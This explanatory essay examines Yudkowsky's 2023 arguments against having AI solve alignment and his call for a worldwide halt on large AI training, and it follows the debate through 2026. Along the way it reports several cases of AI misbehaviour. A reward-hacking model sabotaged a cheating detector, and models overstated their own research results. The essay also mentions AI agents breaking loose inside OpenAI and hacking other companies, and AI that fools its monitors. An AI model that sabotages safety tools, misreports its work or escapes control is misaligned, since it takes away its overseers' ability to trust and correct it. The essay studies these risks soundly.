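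One of Yudkowsky's objections to having an AI solve alignment was that the plan is circular. A superintelligence could give the right answer if it wanted to, for example because a powerful alien called Omega had offered it a reward. Without Omega, people would have to make it want to help them honestly, which would require them to have already solved alignment.

This is a good answer about a superintelligence, but Adams had asked about something weaker. People can get useful work out of an AI they don't fully trust if they restrict what it can do, check what it produces and can survive its mistakes. The plan is circular only if any AI clever enough to help would also be clever enough to fool its supervisors. That may be so, but Yudkowsky didn't argue for it in the session. One LessWrong reader imagined a machine that could do science, including alignment research, without being an agent with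 plans of its own. Another couldn't see how it would work without becoming an agent.

Yudkowsky also argued that alignment is one of the hardest tasks to align an AI to do, because the AI would have to think about so much, including computers, human minds, people trying to break it, and even distant superintelligences that might exploit its attempts to imagine them. He would rather have an AI that thought only about nanotechnology, where the problems are in physics and chemistry. As an illustration, he suggested safely turning all GPUs, the chips used to train advanced AI, into Rubik's cubes, which would stop a competitor from destroying the world two weeks later. He stressed that nobody should try this.

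A narrow AI would be safer, but it may not be easier to make. The leading models became capable by learning from text on nearly every subject, so they already know a lot about people and computers. Pope included alignment research papers among the things AIs have plenty of examples of, but there are no examples of anyone building a working nanofactory.

The third argument was that claims about alignment are hard to check. Yudkowsky said his listeners could hardly tell whether he was telling them the truth about alignment, but could more easily check a claim about the tensile strength of sapphire. An AI that lied about alignment would be hard to catch for the same reason.

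Pope disagreed with Yudkowsky about most things, but he gave some of the best evidence for this point. He wrote that people in computer security can tell when they have broken a system, whereas when someone publishes a result in alignment, everyone disagrees about what it means. He described a dispute over whether training could produce patterns that exploit its flaws to preserve themselves. One researcher produced such a pattern in a simulation with 16 dimensions. About two and a half years later, another researcher used 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which weakly suggested that the problem shrinks in larger systems. People still disagreed about what this meant for real models.

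Some alignment work is easier to check. For instance, researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether a new monitor catches it. But they know what to look for in that test, and they wouldn't with a superintelligence.

### What has happened since

OpenAI soon tried something very similar to Adams's idea. In July 2023, it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, then use a lot of computing power to scale up the AI's work.

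*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. Researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes, and GPT-4 did better than the weak model. On language tasks, a method that reinforced GPT-4's own answers when they differed from the weak model's typically closed nearly 80% of the gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. GPT-4 did much worse at learning which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what alignment requires.

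OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The plan was meant to run for four years and ended after ten months, so its end is stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether an AI could do the work.

OpenAI kept pursuing automated research. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), it announced that it had built a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also work on alignment. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

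OpenAI gave more detail in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, which runs a model after training. These figures cover OpenAI's research in general, so they don't measure how good the agents are at alignment.

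Epoch AI gave two models a more open-ended problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the problem.

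The write-ups by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results. Epoch AI could catch this because it could measure how well the models' methods worked and compare them with the human method. Nobody could test a proposal for aligning a superintelligence this way before building the superintelligence.

An AI might also do bad alignment work on purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a case of this. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. They had set the model up to learn to cheat, so the 12% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary models would attempt such sabotage. When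 they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In an October review, METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, guessed that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. An AI that could solve alignment for people would probably have to be more capable than these models, so METR's main reason for thinking the risk low would not apply to it.

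## From closing OpenAI to a worldwide halt, 2023 to 2026

If neither people nor AI can solve alignment in time, the alternative is not to build a superintelligence. Hoffman came close to asking about this in the episode when he offered Yudkowsky "God mode" over AI research for the 2020s. Yudkowsky said he would shut down all the large GPU clusters, where companies train advanced AI. Then he would put the famous scientists and talented young people on a large island to invent a kind of AI that people could understand. Even with those powers, he thought ten years was very little time.

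He saw no way to get there without them. He suspected that any hope lay in a technical solution, since technical problems at least have solutions in principle. He said that anyone hoping for a political solution had "frankly not understood the technical problem".

### Laundry detergent and nuclear weapons

Adams asked why countries couldn't agree to be careful with AI, given that they had owned nuclear weapons since the 1940s without destroying the world. Yudkowsky answered with the laundry detergent comparison, which he repeated later in the session.

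He said politicians might limit the size of the heaps if all the scientists calculated the same danger point, but nobody can calculate it. They would also have to enforce the limit in every country, including one whose dictator thinks the danger is nonsense and wants the gold. He didn't expect a smaller disaster to teach people much. If robotic cars killed 100,000 people by crashing into each other, people wouldn't see it as a warning about superintelligence.

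He was right that the missing limit makes agreement harder. But detergent is a poor stand-in for the material because anyone can make it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) that leading AI companies need huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Governments can control these chips, much as they control enriched uranium.

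Controlling uranium hasn't made nuclear diplomacy easy, though. *Three Strikes* (2026), from the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, reports that the latest conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus, the third in a row to fail this way. The last arms control agreement between the United States and Russia has expired. If countries struggle to agree about a weapon whose effects they all understand, Yudkowsky had good reason to expect agreement on AI to be harder.

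### What he told OpenAI to do

Hoffman asked whether AI companies were being responsible. According to *Transcript*, Yudkowsky replied that OpenAI had an alignment department because some of its early funders had asked about ethics, and the company had decided it could buy some. He said companies took one or two ideas from alignment research, used them for as long as they helped, and then kept going at full speed because neither Microsoft nor Google wanted to lose to the other.

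His example of a borrowed idea was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped make ChatGPT possible. He credited it to Paul Christiano and doubted that it had come through OpenAI, though he said he hadn't checked. But Christiano developed it while working at OpenAI, so the company hadn't simply borrowed the idea.

Adams guessed that Yudkowsky would want OpenAI to stop work altogether. Yudkowsky said that if he were its dictator, he would start by renaming it "ClosedAI". OpenAI was keeping its research private while calling itself open, which made secrecy look like a sleazy way to make money. He wanted secrecy to look like something companies do together so that humanity doesn't die. He would also end the deal with Microsoft, if that was possible, and stop the hype. If the company needed money, it could sell to businesses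 without attracting attention or visibly pushing the field forward. Its researchers would try to build systems that were easier to align, not just more powerful.

Yudkowsky expected OpenAI to fail even then, but to fail with more dignity. By dignity he means acting to improve the odds, or at least not worsen them, even when one expects to lose. He had announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy on 1 April 2022. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the announcement ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

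Hoffman took this to mean that the real danger was sharing AI research openly, and that keeping it private might be enough. Yudkowsky immediately corrected him, saying that open-sourcing was "a less dignified path straight off the edge", but that keeping everything in the right hands would kill people too. He said a company that kept a dangerous method to itself would at least not have killed everyone itself, but others would go on to do so.

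One company can't save anybody by stopping if the others carry on. If nobody can solve alignment in time either, people survive only if every company and every government stops. Yudkowsky didn't draw that conclusion in the session. He had already described such a worldwide ban in the episode, but only to ask how anyone could possibly get there.

### The proposal in TIME

On 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for that ban in TIME. An open letter released the same day asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He respected the people who signed it but didn't sign it himself, because he thought it asked for far too little. Getting from the first work on AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought making a superintelligence safe could easily take half that long, or about 30 years.

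He wanted the halt to be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down all the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, he wanted the members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

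The limit on computing power would have to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. If training became twice as efficient every year, the limit would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years to keep AI at the same level. Carlsmith considers this one of the biggest difficulties for any halt. Governments can count chips, but they can't easily monitor research that needs only a whiteboard, and each improvement in efficiency makes any chips they miss more dangerous.

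Yudkowsky's view of the public had changed since the episode. Friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry heard that the technology was dangerous, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". In an interview the next day, he said he had always assumed that a halt had no popular support, and that he might have been wrong. He thought it foolish and undignified not even to try to say what ought to be done.

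Second-hand reports from friends are weak evidence, and public sympathy in America would not get China to sign an agreement. Yudkowsky himself wrote two days after the article appeared that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and still expected everyone to die.

The interviewer also asked what people would do with the extra time, since alignment might not be solved in a few years. Yudkowsky agreed it wouldn't be. He hoped people would use the time to make humans smarter, which is why the article allowed one possible exception for AI trained only on biology. He would drop that exception if it complicated the agreement.

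When asked why not wait until a GPT-6 made the danger obvious, Yudkowsky replied that training methods would keep improving during a halt. If the halt began with more capable systems, he said, those improvements would lead to dangerous ones sooner. By the time a GPT-6 existed, people might also depend on the systems too much to stop.

### The risk of war

Yudkowsky meant that the members should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. Some readers thought he had called for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, but he wrote that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. The confusion is understandable, because in the episode he had asked how the United States and China could ever agree to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He gave that as an example of something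 he couldn't imagine happening, and the article contains nothing like it.

Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. He also argued that countries should say well in advance what they would fight over, so that nobody starts a war by wrongly expecting them to back down.

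Whether a halt is worth that risk depends partly on how likely extinction is without one. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalled that Yudkowsky had put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, once suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) also quotes him as later saying that the risk was more than 50%.

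To illustrate roughly how much this matters, suppose there are 8 billion people, a nuclear war would kill half of them, and a halt would certainly prevent extinction.

- **At a 99% chance of extinction,** going ahead costs 7.9 billion lives on average. A nuclear war would cost 4 billion, so the halt would be better even if it made war certain.
- **At a 10% chance,** going ahead costs 0.8 billion lives on average. The halt is then better only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 20 percentage points.

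If the halt has a one in five chance of working, those limits fall to about 40 points and 4 points. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would count in favour of a halt, and any cures that a safe superintelligence might find for diseases, which would count against it. Someone much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky could still accept some risk of war, but a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would need much better evidence that the halt would work.

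### From an article to a draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the demand in their 2025 book. They suggested a very low limit, under which nobody could own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

That November, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which was already more than two years old, at about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 20 times the limit. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at their theoretical top speed to reach the limit, so small hidden clusters would be of limited use unless training became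 much more efficient. Members would track chips, inspect the places that house them and check how the chips are used. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, which is harder to verify.

MIRI opposes replacing the companies with a single government-run project. Even if one international group did all the work under tight controls, MIRI (2025) argued, by far the most likely result would be that everyone dies. Stopping everyone keeps the agreement simple, because its members don't have to decide who may continue. Carlsmith thinks they might have to decide quite soon anyway. If some AI development continues despite a halt, they can't wait decades for alignment research, and must agree on who will do it and when AI is safe enough to develop further. Doing that together could mean sharing valuable secrets with rivals.

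Carlsmith also worries that a halt could concentrate power or give authoritarian countries an advantage, but he thinks there is a strong case for at least developing the ability to slow down. In some scenarios, slowing down may be humanity's only way to survive, and opponents who admit this but reject any slowdown are in effect saying that "our plan is to die". This is a good reason to prepare for a halt, but it doesn't show that governments would do more good than harm by imposing one now.

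*AI pause will likely backfire* takes the worry about power further, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would make permanent global tyranny too likely, so even a successful pause would do more harm than good. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), Katja Grace says people worry far too much that AI development would never restart, and compares them to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She is probably right that people wouldn't forget about a technology this useful, but a government that had gained power by enforcing the halt might have its own reasons not to end it.

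People who raise China as an objection often misunderstand the proposal. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue from Scott Alexander's blog, the opponent keeps complaining that China would race ahead while America paused, although the supporter is proposing that both countries stop. The supporter admits that China might refuse or cheat in secret, which is a much better objection. The supporter also points out that people could keep using existing chatbots, because only the training of new ones would stop.

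By September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares had more events to cite, and they reviewed the book's first year with Duncan Sabien in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Congressman Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress in January. AI agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and in July they had hacked other companies. In 2023, Yudkowsky had doubted that politicians would ever see the danger clearly enough to act. The incidents with AI agents make the danger easier to see, but nobody can tell from them how capable an AI must be to kill everyone.

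### Whether one company should stop alone

While there is no halt, people at AI companies have to decide what to do. Alexander argued in *Against SURA* (31 October 2026) against telling them simply to stop. SURA is his name for the view that companies, employees and countries should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", whatever their rivals do. He prefers a global halt, hopefully lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the companies that care most about alignment to be in the lead. They would pause together for as long as their lead allowed, perhaps two months or six, and use nearly superintelligent AIs for alignment research. They would release their own superintelligence just before less careful companies caught up.

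Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (November 2026) that a sensible company would pause its work on more capable AI, but not unconditionally. It would move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if its rivals didn't follow. This is quite close to what Yudkowsky had told OpenAI to do in 2023, except that Irving thinks the pause could persuade others to stop.

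Irving also argued that companies would find it no easier to promise a pause on condition that others join in, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about each other. That is a fair point, but a company following his plan would face a similar problem in judging whether its rivals had stopped.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that Alexander's fallback amounts to ordinary racing, because in both cases people who think they are the good guys build dangerous AI as fast as they can. This is true until the last few months, when Alexander's companies are supposed to stop and use their lead to work on safety. The difference therefore depends on whether they would stop, and Alexander accepts that they might not. According to Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander replied to Buterin that he had repeatedly said his first choice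 was a mutual pause that included governments.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that a halt will probably fail and that much of the remaining hope lies in the fallback. But he expected reasonable calls to stop to also help the fallback, if they affected it at all.

This dispute depends on whether anyone could align a superintelligence in a few months with help from an AI that is nearly superintelligent itself. Yudkowsky thinks this has almost no chance of working, so in his view a company that drops out of the race gives up nothing of value. Someone who gives the plan even a one in three chance would see dropping out as a much greater loss.

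### What companies and governments had done by December 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since resumed, without giving models live internet access during frontier training. It can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These controls would be useful in a worldwide halt, but OpenAI decides when to pause and when to resume.

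In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described the legislation he wanted. Companies would have to assess their risks and let outside evaluators work inside the labs to test their models. The government could block a risky training run. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

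Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would slow companies down and might stop a particular model, but it relies on officials recognising a dangerous training run in time. Yudkowsky's detergent comparison implies that they can't, and a three-month wait is very short compared with the thirty years he thought the problem might take.

Others think even national legislation may come too late. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) guessed that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slowed down. He therefore urged campaigners to seek a pause, or much slower development, within 6 to 12 months. He recommended starting with the AI companies and California, and lobbying Washington if there was an incident about ten times as severe as that summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

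No worldwide halt was in force by December 2026. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature, and his adviser David Sacks had dismissed even Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture".
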